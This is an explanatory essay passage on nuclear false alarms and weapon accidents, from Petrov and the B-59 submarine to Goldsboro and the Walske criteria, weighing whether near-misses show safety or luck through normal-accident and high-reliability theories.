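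Petrov's decision depended heavily on the alarm showing only five missiles. He had learned that an American first strike would involve many more, so his reasoning was reasonable, but it worked only because this error happened to produce a small number. NORAD's false alarms had shown hundreds or thousands of missiles, and the same reasoning would not have exposed them. Nobody knows what he would have done if the system had mistaken sunlight reflected off the clouds for 500 missiles.

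Accounts differ on whether Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. The popular account credits him alone with preventing a nuclear war, and in Kimball's version he defied protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. According to Korducki, he called his commanders and told them the alarm was false. Russia Matters reports that the alerts went automatically to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues think this is possible, because Petrov later described the General Staff calling him to ask for more information. If the alerts did go automatically, he could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, only influenced whether they believed it.

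Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, thinks a launch was very unlikely whatever Petrov had reported. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch. The alert would have gone through the higher command centres of the air defence forces and then the General Staff before reaching the political leadership. False alarms were common, and each level had procedures for checking them.

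Podvig argues that even if the leaders had believed the alert, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to send a launch order but did not launch anything. They would have decided to fire only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In his view, the Soviet Union had organised its forces to survive an attack and then retaliate, and many people wrongly assume that it planned to launch on warning because the United States did. During the 1980s it was preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but still only after the first explosions.

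Other experts have been much more worried. Bruce Blair, an authority on Cold War nuclear strategy, called it the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He described the Soviet system as expecting an attack and ready to retaliate very quickly. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought a false report of attack might have persuaded the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to strike first.

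Podvig has the stronger argument about Petrov's own role. One officer at a satellite centre could neither start a launch nor prevent one, and a false attack would have produced no explosions. It is less certain that frightened leaders would have followed the plan. Podvig seems to have become more confident about this over time. In their 2000 article, Podvig, Forden and Postol said it was unclear what arrangements for authorising a launch existed in 1983, and called the incident "all but disastrous".

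Even on Podvig's account, Petrov did something difficult. The designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the data, so he was contradicting the part of the system they trusted most. He did not know what his superiors would do if he reported that the attack was real. His commander praised him at first, but investigators then pressed him on why he had not written down events as they happened. Petrov said he received no official reward because others would then have had to take the blame for the fault, probably including the influential scientists who designed the system.

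### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

If Podvig is right, Petrov's alarm would have had to pass through several levels before anyone could act on it. An alarm in 1995 did reach the Russian president. On 25 January that year, scientists in Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radars it looked like the start of an American attack, perhaps a single missile from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

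President Boris Yeltsin reported activating the portable system a Russian president can use to authorise a nuclear launch, according to Kimball. The crews kept tracking the rocket until they could tell it was not heading for Russia.

Activating the system is different from ordering a launch, and Yeltsin's own statement doesn't make clear how seriously he took the warning. Russian planners had a reason to take even a single missile seriously, though it was an odd way to begin a nuclear war, as Petrov had thought five would be. A nuclear explosion high above the country could disable radars and communications before a larger attack.

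### Two near-launches in October 1962

One false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis began at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, and it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had heard that there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they believed that war had begun.

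The fighters were about to take off when the base commander contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them. The intruder was probably a bear. Sagan recounts the episode in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The danger was that pilots carrying nuclear weapons would have been flying over the United States believing a war was under way. The weapons were for shooting down bombers, so taking off would not itself have been an attack on the Soviet Union.

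Two days later, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic. The Americans did not know that one of its torpedoes had a nuclear warhead. The evidence that anyone formally vetoed a launch is thin, though in the popular account the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered one and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, vetoed the order.

The story became known largely through Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes a crew close to collapse. The batteries were almost empty, most compartments were at 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the carbon dioxide. American ships had been dropping practice depth charges around them for hours to make the submarine surface, but to the crew it felt like an attack. Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, lost his temper and ordered the officer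 in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Then he calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

In Orlov's account, the order was to prepare the torpedo, and he does not mention a vote or a veto. When the National Security Archive published his recollections, it called his description of the order controversial.

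A later account, from the National Security Archive (2022), instead places the crisis after the submarine had surfaced. It draws on historian Svetlana Savranskaya's 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group. When Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, American aircraft were flying just overhead, shining searchlights and firing their guns. He thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

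Neither Orlov nor Ketov was on the tower to see this. Arkhipov was, but when he spoke about that night in public in 1997, he avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo and his own part in the decision. He said only that a captain who was blinded and shocked might have dived without thinking, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or past it. He was also angry that the story had become public, which he regarded as an attempt to disgrace Soviet military leaders, so his silence about the torpedo is weak evidence either way.

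Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines in the Cuban missile crisis*, concludes that poor communications, failing equipment and the pressure of being hunted might have led Soviet commanders, on more than one occasion, to consider using nuclear torpedoes. This conclusion is more cautious than the popular story and does not depend on anyone having vetoed a launch.

The two accounts disagree about where Savitsky gave the order and exactly what he ordered, but in both he believed that war might have started, and others helped calm him down. He had no working link to Moscow and no second sensor. If he had fired, the result would have resembled an inadvertent war started by a single captain. In the Archive's account, the blocked stairway may have mattered as much as Arkhipov's judgment.

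### A missile that flew, March 2022

In all of these cases somebody recognised the mistake before a weapon was launched, but nobody did on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile. The missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

India's defence ministry first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Five months later, an air force inquiry found that three officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. India did not grant Pakistan's request for a joint investigation, so the public account of the cause comes almost entirely from India, which fired the missile.

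The Indian missile was not nuclear, but both India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officers had only minutes to decide what the unannounced launch meant. Pakistan did not fire back, but nobody had stopped the missile itself, so this restraint could only prevent further harm.

The table gives the layer that did most to stop each event, though several had more than one.

| Event | Main layer | What happened |
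|---|---|---|
| Volk Field, October 1962 | Procedure | The base commander checked with Duluth, and an officer stopped the fighters on the runway |
| B-59, October 1962 | A person's doubt, perhaps with chance | Arkhipov calmed the captain, and a blocked stairway may have delayed the order |
| NORAD test data, November 1979 | Second sensor | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Second sensor | Sensors showed no launches, and the numbers made no sense |
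| Petrov, September 1983 | A person's doubt | Petrov judged five missiles too few for an attack; on Podvig's view, later procedures would also have prevented a launch |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Procedure | Radar crews kept tracking the rocket until its path ruled out an attack |
| Indian missile, March 2022 | None before launch | The missile had no warhead and by chance hit nobody |

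## What happened to the weapons that were dropped, burned or lost?

People caught the false alarms before anyone launched a weapon, but whether a bomb explodes after falling from a damaged aircraft depends on its design.

### What a nuclear explosion requires

In a typical bomb, a piece of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, called the pit, sits inside a shell of ordinary high explosive. The firing system has to set off the shell at many points at once so the blast squeezes the pit evenly from all sides. In a hydrogen bomb, the resulting nuclear explosion ignites a second stage that makes the total blast far larger.

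A crash or fire is likely to set off the explosive shell at only one point. The lopsided blast usually tears the pit apart without causing a nuclear explosion, though it can kill people nearby and scatter plutonium. However, Wellerstein notes in *The final switch* (2013) that some American designs carried a real risk of a nuclear explosion even if the shell went off at one point. An accident could also trigger the firing system, which would set off the whole shell as designed and could cause a nuclear explosion.

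Early American bombs had a simple protection against accidental nuclear explosions. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes how crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and usually inserted it during flight. Without the capsule, a nuclear explosion was impossible. But capsules were hard to keep track of and exposed workers to radiation, and nobody could insert one into a missile's warhead in flight. In the late 1950s engineers moved to sealed-pit weapons, which contained the nuclear material from the start and relied on switches to keep electricity away from the detonators.

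In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion with the new design a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first. That August an officer told President Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the probability "approaches zero". Both statements are in documents from the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

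### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air. It broke up, killing three of its eight crew, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), one such bomb was 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

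Wellerstein quotes a once-secret review by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons, that explains what happened inside the first bomb:

1. A pin kept the bomb's generator from working. A cord ran from the pin to the cockpit so that the crew could pull it out, and the twisting aircraft pulled it out instead.
2. As the bomb fell from the bay, a cable came loose and the generator began to supply power.
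3. Switches that sensed air pressure operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The signal did not reach the detonators because the ready/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* summarises a 1969 memo about the accident by Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, subtitled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb, three of which had been damaged or activated by the breakup and fall. Only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Jones did not trust that switch either, because aircraft had flown with it wrongly set to "arm" after short circuits or human error.

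The opposing view is that the safety system worked. The crew had not armed the bomb, and the switch that recorded their decision worked as intended. An internal Sandia film, which Wellerstein transcribes, includes both interpretations, that the bomb worked exactly as designed and that every switch but one had operated. It also mentions about 30 incidents in which the ready/safe switch had operated inadvertently.

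Both descriptions are accurate, but Jones's is more useful for estimating the risk. As with the two kinds of warning sensor, extra safeguards add much protection only if they fail independently, and at Goldsboro they did not. Several responded to the conditions of a drop, which are much the same whether a bomb falls from a wrecked aircraft or is released over a target. The chance of an explosion was therefore close to the chance that the last switch was wrongly set. The 30 or so incidents show that this could happen, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many weapons and flights they came from.

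In one such incident the following year, four bombs at an overseas base were found with their ready/safe switches in the armed position, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by an engineer who led safety work at the lab. Investigators took seven months to discover that a loose nut in the aircraft had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the crew's controls. The Defense Department did not count this as an accident because it did not meet the official definition.

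The second Goldsboro bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the indicator on its ready/safe switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts. The Archive concludes that this bomb was not close to a nuclear explosion. The Sandia review reports that the bomb's conventional explosive detonated on impact, but the official account is that the bomb broke apart without an explosion. A part containing uranium sank into waterlogged farmland. Crews dug 50 feet down without recovering it, and the Air Force bought the right to control digging there.

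Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made this type of bomb safer in such a crash, according to Stevens, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After Goldsboro, the Air Force withdrew these bombs until they had been modified. Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, later told officials that "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted nuclear explosions in crashes in North Carolina and Texas.

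### Other accidents, and the harm they did

On 27 July 1956 an American B-47 slid off the runway at Lakenheath in England and crashed into a building that held several nuclear bombs. The bombs were damaged but did not burn or explode. The official list of accidents, the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, reports that there were no capsules of nuclear material in the building, so the danger was a large conventional explosion. A former Air Force officer who was there, quoted in *The Broken Arrow Project*, credited the outcome to "tremendous heroism, good fortune and the will of God".

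On 5 February 1958 a B-47 carrying a hydrogen bomb collided with a fighter near Savannah, Georgia. The bomber's pilot tried three times to land, but the damaged aircraft could not slow down enough. The crew dropped the bomb into shallow water off Tybee Island to avoid a conventional explosion at the air base. Searchers covered three square miles over about two months and never found it. According to the official account, the bomb's nuclear capsule was not on the aircraft.

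The two worst cases of contamination came from bombers on airborne alert. On 17 January 1966, a B-52 and its refuelling tanker collided over Palomares in Spain, killing seven of the eleven men on board. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on the ground and scattered plutonium. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and took nearly three months to recover another of the bombs from the sea. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland. One of the seven crew died, and fire destroyed all four bombs. Cleanup teams removed 237,000 cubic feet (about 6,700 cubic metres) of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris over four months.

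On 19 September 1980 a repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket down the silo. It bounced into the missile and punctured a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one man and injuring 21 others, but the warhead came to rest intact.

In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a B-52, believing the warheads were dummies, and flew them to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake. Safer switches cannot stop people from losing track of a weapon. They also did not reveal a 2008 fire in a Minuteman missile silo in Wyoming, which Weaver says nobody knew about for five days.

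The death counts given in the official list of 32 accidents add up to 61, and the list includes two more aircraft whose whole crews died. Most of these people would probably have died in the same crashes without a nuclear weapon on board. The clearest possible exception is a B-29 crash in California in August 1950. Firefighters had been at work for 12 to 15 minutes when the bomb's conventional explosive detonated, and the crash and explosion together killed 19 people. The list describes the contamination at most other sites as slight or limited to the wreckage. These are the military's own descriptions, and Weaver, a Sandia engineer, writes that the military often understated how severe accidents were.

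### The weapons that nobody recovered

The official list includes five weapons that sank and stayed lost.

| Date | What was lost | Nuclear material inside, by the official account |
|---|---|---|
| July 1957 | Two bombs that a cargo plane's crew threw into the Atlantic after losing engine power | None installed |
| February 1958 | The Tybee Island bomb | No capsule |
| September 1959 | An anti-submarine weapon in a Navy aircraft that crashed in the Pacific | None |
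| December 1965 | A bomb on a jet that rolled off an aircraft carrier in the Pacific, along with its pilot | Not stated |

Two capsules without bombs also disappeared with a B-47 over the Mediterranean in March 1956. Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows* counts six lost weapons. That total depends partly on an accident in the Atlantic in spring 1968, which may have been the sinking of the submarine Scorpion. The details of the accident were still secret when the Defense Department published its list.

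### Safer weapons

The Air Force ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. The Defense Department gives three reasons: the accidents, the rising cost, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The bombers had become less important to deterrence, so grounding them weakened it less than it would have a few years earlier.

Engineers also changed the weapons to make them one-point safe, which means that if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion is less than one in a million. This protects against a lopsided blast, but it would not have helped with the first bomb at Goldsboro, where the danger came from the normal firing system.

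In the late 1960s Sandia set up a department to study how weapons behaved in accidents. According to Weaver, its engineers found that fire could melt circuit boards and create new connections, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They displayed the damaged parts in a "burned board room" for managers and defence officials. Their solution was Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which puts the detonators and firing circuits behind a barrier against stray electricity.

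An arming signal can pass the barrier only through strong links, which are switches that should stay off even when an accident damages them. A strong link turns on only after receiving a complicated pattern of signals. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently. The old ready/safe switch needed only 28 volts, which a loose wire could supply.

Strong links can still fail in a hot enough fire, so the weapon also has a weak link, a part that it needs in order to explode and that breaks early, often by melting. The weak link should make the weapon useless before the strong links stop keeping electricity out. Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar in the same fire.

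None of this prevents the conventional explosive from detonating and scattering plutonium, as it did at Palomares. Insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by impact or fire, reduces that risk. According to *Nuclear weapon safety*, a safety panel recommended both it and fire-resistant pits for all bombs and cruise missiles launched from aircraft.

Code locks, known as permissive action links, protect against unauthorised use. President Kennedy ordered them in June 1962 for American weapons deployed in support of NATO. Sandia kept them separate from the safety switches because the two have conflicting purposes. Stevens explains that a safety switch should turn on as late as possible, preferably after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target, while a code lock should open as soon as the order arrives so that the weapon is ready.

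Readiness sometimes took priority over safety. In Europe, ageing F-4 fighters stood on alert with the B61-5, the first bomb with the new safety hardware, but they could not send its strong link the right pattern in flight. Stevens wanted ground crews to send the pattern as late as possible. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link when it loaded the bombs, which left them on alert without one of their two main protections.

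The improvements spread slowly. In the mid-1970s Sandia found that it could not predict when any weapon in the stockpile might explode in certain accidents, and it identified four types that needed urgent review. According to the Archive, senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had yet exploded by accident, they could do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. As late as 1990, only half the weapons had the enhanced safety design.

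### One in a billion and one in a million

Before 1968 the armed forces and laboratories had no agreed way to state how safe a weapon should be. Weaver describes one early study that assumed the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a limit of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for atomic bombs.

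A typical requirement in the 1960s was a probability of one in a million, without specifying whether this was per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, saw the problem. If it meant one in a million per weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk was

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

which Stevens says was clearly unacceptable politically. Walske consulted Sandia's engineers and issued a new standard on 14 March 1968. Stevens reproduces the text, which confirms the figures that later authors usually quote. Before launch, or before a bomb receives its first arming signal, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed:

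- one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- one in a million per weapon for each accident or other abnormal exposure.

For 10,000 weapons, the first limit gives a total risk of one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The second adds a risk that depends on how often accidents happen. If one weapon were in an accident each year, that added risk would be one in a million a year.

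These limits, known as the Walske criteria, apply to malfunctioning components when nobody has sent an arming signal. They do not seem to cover a crew that arms a weapon by mistake. They also do not limit the number of accidents, so an air force whose weapons all met the criteria could still crash its bombers often.

### What 32 accidents can establish

The official list covers 1950 to 1980 and has 32 accidents, none with even a partial nuclear explosion. If the chance of one per accident is p, the chance of getting through all 32 without any is (1 − p)³². Setting this at 5%, as with the 81 years of non-use, gives the upper limit:

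(1 − p)³² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.09

The record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only a chance of nuclear explosion above about 9% per accident. The Walske limit is about 90,000 times lower. Even if the chance were 1% per accident, there would have been a 72% probability of no nuclear explosion in 32 accidents.

In 16 of the 32 accidents, the official descriptions make a nuclear explosion impossible, usually because the bomb had no capsule in it, so those accidents did not really test whether a weapon would explode. Counting only the other 16, none of which caused a nuclear explosion, raises the upper bound on the chance of a nuclear explosion per accident to about 17%. Those 16 accidents involved at least 29 weapons, and counting each weapon separately would lower the bound to about 10%. But bombs in the same crash experience much the same forces, so they are not independent trials.

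The count of 32 is also uncertain. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, report that the Defense Department listed 17 accidents in 1968, 27 by 1977 and then 32. They note that the list omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962, although the department told the press about at least two of them at the time. The list covers only American weapons. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. If each were a fair test of the safeguards, the ceiling would fall to about 0.25%, still 2,500 times the Walske limit, but many were probably too minor to test them.

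Verifying a one-in-a-million chance from experience alone would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. At the rate on the official list, roughly one a year, that many accidents would take about three million years. Nearly all the listed accidents also happened before the standard existed and involved weapons of older design.

Confidence that modern weapons meet the standard therefore rests on engineering, and AI developers have no comparable engineering standard. Testing whether a complete safety system fails only once in a million accidents would take far more parts than the weapons need, so engineers combine simpler systems. Two systems that each fail once in a thousand accidents together meet the limit if they fail independently.

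But suppose some overlooked kind of fire disables both systems at once in one of every 100,000 accidents. The chance that both fail is then about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit, even though each system still passes its own test. The nested barriers and weak links are meant to make such shared failures rare, and engineers check them with computer models and physical tests.

Most experts now seem satisfied that existing American warheads are safe. Participants at a 2012 workshop that Weaver cites were generally not worried, and one said warhead safety was "not something I lose sleep over". But Weaver points out that most engineers in the 1950s and 1960s believed their designs were safe until accidents and tests revealed flaws.

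## Do near-misses that ended well show danger or safety?

None of these false alarms and accidents ended in a nuclear explosion, and analysts disagree about how reassuring that is. If four safeguards fail and a fifth holds, the event is evidence both that four can fail at once and that the fifth works. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents but declined to rate how close each one came to war, because specialists studying the same history reach opposite conclusions.

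How close a near-miss came to an attack is also hard to observe. Baum and colleagues describe a state as attacking only once its inclination to use nuclear weapons crosses a threshold. Tension and false alarms raise that inclination, and in a near-miss it rises towards the threshold without crossing it. Nobody can measure the inclination or the threshold, so a historian who learns that officers were terrified still doesn't know how much more it would have taken for them to fire.

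### The case for safety

The French analyst Bruno Tertrais thinks the danger has been greatly overstated. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged close calls and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He concludes that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, careful and responsible, and that luck does not explain the outcome.

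On this view, the designers of warning systems expected false alarms, so they added second sensors, conference calls and several levels of command. One of these checks usually stopped a false alarm while others remained unused. Counting every such alarm as a near-miss would be like counting every use of a car's brakes as a near-crash.

Some of the best evidence for this reading comes from the Soviet Union. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes an alarm on 13 January 1978 at a radar site in the Far East. The commander wanted to show a visiting party official how the system worked, so he ran its main computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to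 land.

On Podvig's account, a launch was less close than seven minutes suggests, because Soviet leaders would still have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, and nobody began the launch procedure in 1978. Podvig also thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone, since the order required a conference call that probably included the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

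Two broader arguments also suggest safety. Kenneth Waltz thought deterrence made the probability of nuclear war close to zero, and a leader who fears retaliation has a strong reason to doubt an alarm. The historian Francis Gavin writes in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis, more than fifty years earlier, despite many wars and confrontations since.

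### The case for luck

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, studied 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the world had been lucky. According to the report, individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, "often in disobedience of protocol". If following protocol would have led to disaster, then it was not a safeguard, and the next person on duty might follow it.

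One case that Lewis and colleagues discuss is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union and its allies. Soviet intelligence analysts received warnings that war might be imminent but apparently did not pass them to the political leadership. A historian quoted in the study put this down to "common sense or incompetence". The good outcome is a reason to expect another one next time only if the analysts were using common sense.

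Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, has since tried to make the idea of luck more precise. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) observes that political and military leaders have long acknowledged nuclear luck, while scholars have failed to account for it. A useful test of luck in a near-miss is whether the outcome depended on something outside the safeguards, or even on a safeguard failing. By this test, the blocked stairway on the submarine B-59 was luck, while the satellites that contradicted NORAD's display were safeguards that worked.

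A careful officer is harder to classify. Armed forces choose and train their officers, so their good judgment is partly a product of the system. Whether Petrov's doubt was luck depends on how many of his colleagues would also have doubted the alarm.

In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, only one of about thirty centres obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored the standard procedure. Disbelief was therefore normal among these crews, which makes Petrov look less exceptional. However, an alert order is far less serious than a launch order, and one obedient centre in thirty would be alarming if a single centre could start a war.

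The Chatham House list has two weaknesses as evidence about unchosen failures. First, escalating conflict was a cause in five of the 13 cases, including the 1973 Arab–Israeli war and two crises between India and Pakistan, and leaders in those cases were knowingly taking risks. Second, the stories of disobedience are uncertain. Lewis and colleagues credit Petrov with breaking protocol by not passing on the warning, but it probably reached his superiors anyway, and Podvig considers the danger of that night "somewhat exaggerated". A later Chatham House paper (2022) acknowledges much debate about what counts as a near-miss and whether some famous cases qualify.

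The two readings are easier to combine than they sound. In *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, Knopf (2024) lists the main explanations for the absence of nuclear war and dismisses none of them: deterrence, a lack of situations where nuclear weapons would have been useful in battle, a moral taboo, and luck. Simon Beard, who studies human extinction, regards near-misses as "a systemic feature" of the ability to do so much damage so quickly, but he thinks each one had only a small chance of becoming something worse, because calm judgment tends to prevail.

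### Normal accidents and high reliability

This dispute rests on an older one about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that two properties together make serious accidents unavoidable in the long run.

Perrow identified two properties that together make accidents inevitable: complexity and tight coupling. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. A system with only one of these properties is easier to manage. A university is complex, but its mistakes develop slowly enough for people to correct them, while a dam can fail quickly,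 but engineers understand fairly well how that happens. In a system with both properties, some combination of small faults will eventually get past the safeguards before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, though they can still be very rare.

Researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, developed high-reliability theory by studying organisations with surprisingly few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this success to leaders who put safety first, backups for important parts, constant training and a habit of learning from errors. They also found that people on the spot had the authority to stop an operation that looked unsafe.

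Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety*. This was a hard test for Perrow's, because the country's nuclear forces had never caused an accidental war. Sagan still concluded that the near-misses fitted Perrow's theory better.

His account of the 1968 crash at Thule shows why. The B-52 had been circling near the base to watch its early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base was still there, which would help commanders tell a broken communications link from an attack. But this safeguard also created a new way to get a false alarm, because the bomber carried four hydrogen bombs close to the radar. If one had exploded in the crash and destroyed the base, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as commanders would have expected in a real attack.

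Lewis and colleagues add another kind of accident, which the sociologist John Downer calls epistemic, in which a reasonable scientific or engineering assumption turns out to be wrong. The 1983 false alarm was probably one, since the Soviet satellites' designers had expected the atmosphere to filter out most reflected sunlight. A wrong assumption can cause the same accident repeatedly until someone corrects it, whereas the kind of unlucky combination of faults that Perrow describes may never happen again.

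Supporters of either theory can explain almost any near-miss after the fact. One side can credit the backup that worked, and the other can point to everything that failed before it. To choose between the theories, we need evidence that would be more common if one were true than if the other were.

### Were the layers independent, and did the faults return?

Backups protect as well as high-reliability theorists expect only if they tend to fail separately. The record is mixed. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the faults in the display and communications equipment did not affect the satellites and radars. At Goldsboro, one event, the bomber's breakup, defeated several of the bomb's safety mechanisms.

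Human checks can also fail together. Podvig thinks Soviet officers could dismiss false alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war. If officers at every level shared this belief, a crisis would make all of them less likely to dismiss a false alarm.

Suppose a false alarm has to get past three officers. In calm periods each wrongly accepts it one time in ten, and in a crisis one time in two. Their errors are otherwise independent. The chance that all three accept it is then

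calm: 0.1³ = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

crisis: 0.5³ = 0.125, or 1 in 8

If only 2% of false alarms happen during crises, the average chance is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.125 ≈ 0.0035, or about 1 in 290. Crises account for 72% of that risk. An analyst who had seen alarms only in calm periods would underestimate the average risk by a factor of more than three and the risk in a crisis by a factor of 125.

Most of the 13 Chatham House cases occurred in tense periods. This is some evidence that the checks work under pressure, but several were crises between states with no false alarm to check.

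The theories also differ on whether faults should recur. An organisation that learns from its mistakes should not keep repeating them. Several repairs seem to have worked. NORAD moved its tests off the live system after 1979, and Norway changed how it announced rocket launches after 1995. After two nuclear-armed missiles exploded in their silos in 1967, the Soviet Union adopted safer procedures, such as installing the warhead only after the missile was in the silo and fuelled. An official account reports no further explosions of this kind.

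But similar faults appeared elsewhere. In March 1979, fourteen months after the demonstration in the Far East, Soviet operators used the path of an American missile for calibration, and their warning system treated it as a real attack. Eight months later, test data caused the false alarm at NORAD. Operators on both sides had made similar mistakes three times in 22 months. Secrecy would have made it very hard for either country to learn from the other.

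Careless handling of weapons has been even harder to eliminate. Lewis and colleagues report that the Air Force had identified similar sloppy practices at least four times before crews at Minot mistakenly loaded nuclear missiles onto a bomber in 2007. The defense secretary visited Minot the following year and told its staff there was no room for error. In 2013 the base received a "D" in a safety assessment, and the Air Force removed 17 officers from launch duty.

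This evidence supports high-reliability theory for particular pieces of equipment, whose faults engineers could find and fix. Sagan's more pessimistic view fits the evidence on whole organisations better. Podvig thinks we can't tell from the Soviet record whether the institutions learned, because nobody compiled a systematic account of the incidents.

Podvig also found that the low reliability of Soviet warning systems was itself a protection. Operators knew that the systems often malfunctioned, so they tended to interpret strange signals as faults. If that is right, improving a warning system produces fewer false alarms but makes operators more likely to believe the ones that remain.

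### How people judge a lucky escape

Whether an organisation learns from a near-miss depends on whether its staff see it as a failure. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) found that people often see near-misses as successes.

In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission who had made several questionable decisions under time pressure, including skipping an investigation of a possible design flaw. Every participant read about the same decisions, but the story had one of three endings: the spacecraft worked without trouble, the flaw caused a problem that was harmless only because of where the sun happened to be, or the flaw caused the same problem and, without that luck, the mission failed. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free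 flight, and less favourably after the failure.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through such weather before were more willing to drive. This can be reasonable when the risk is unknown, since each escape is a little evidence that the risk is low. But if the odds are already known, an earlier escape should not change them.

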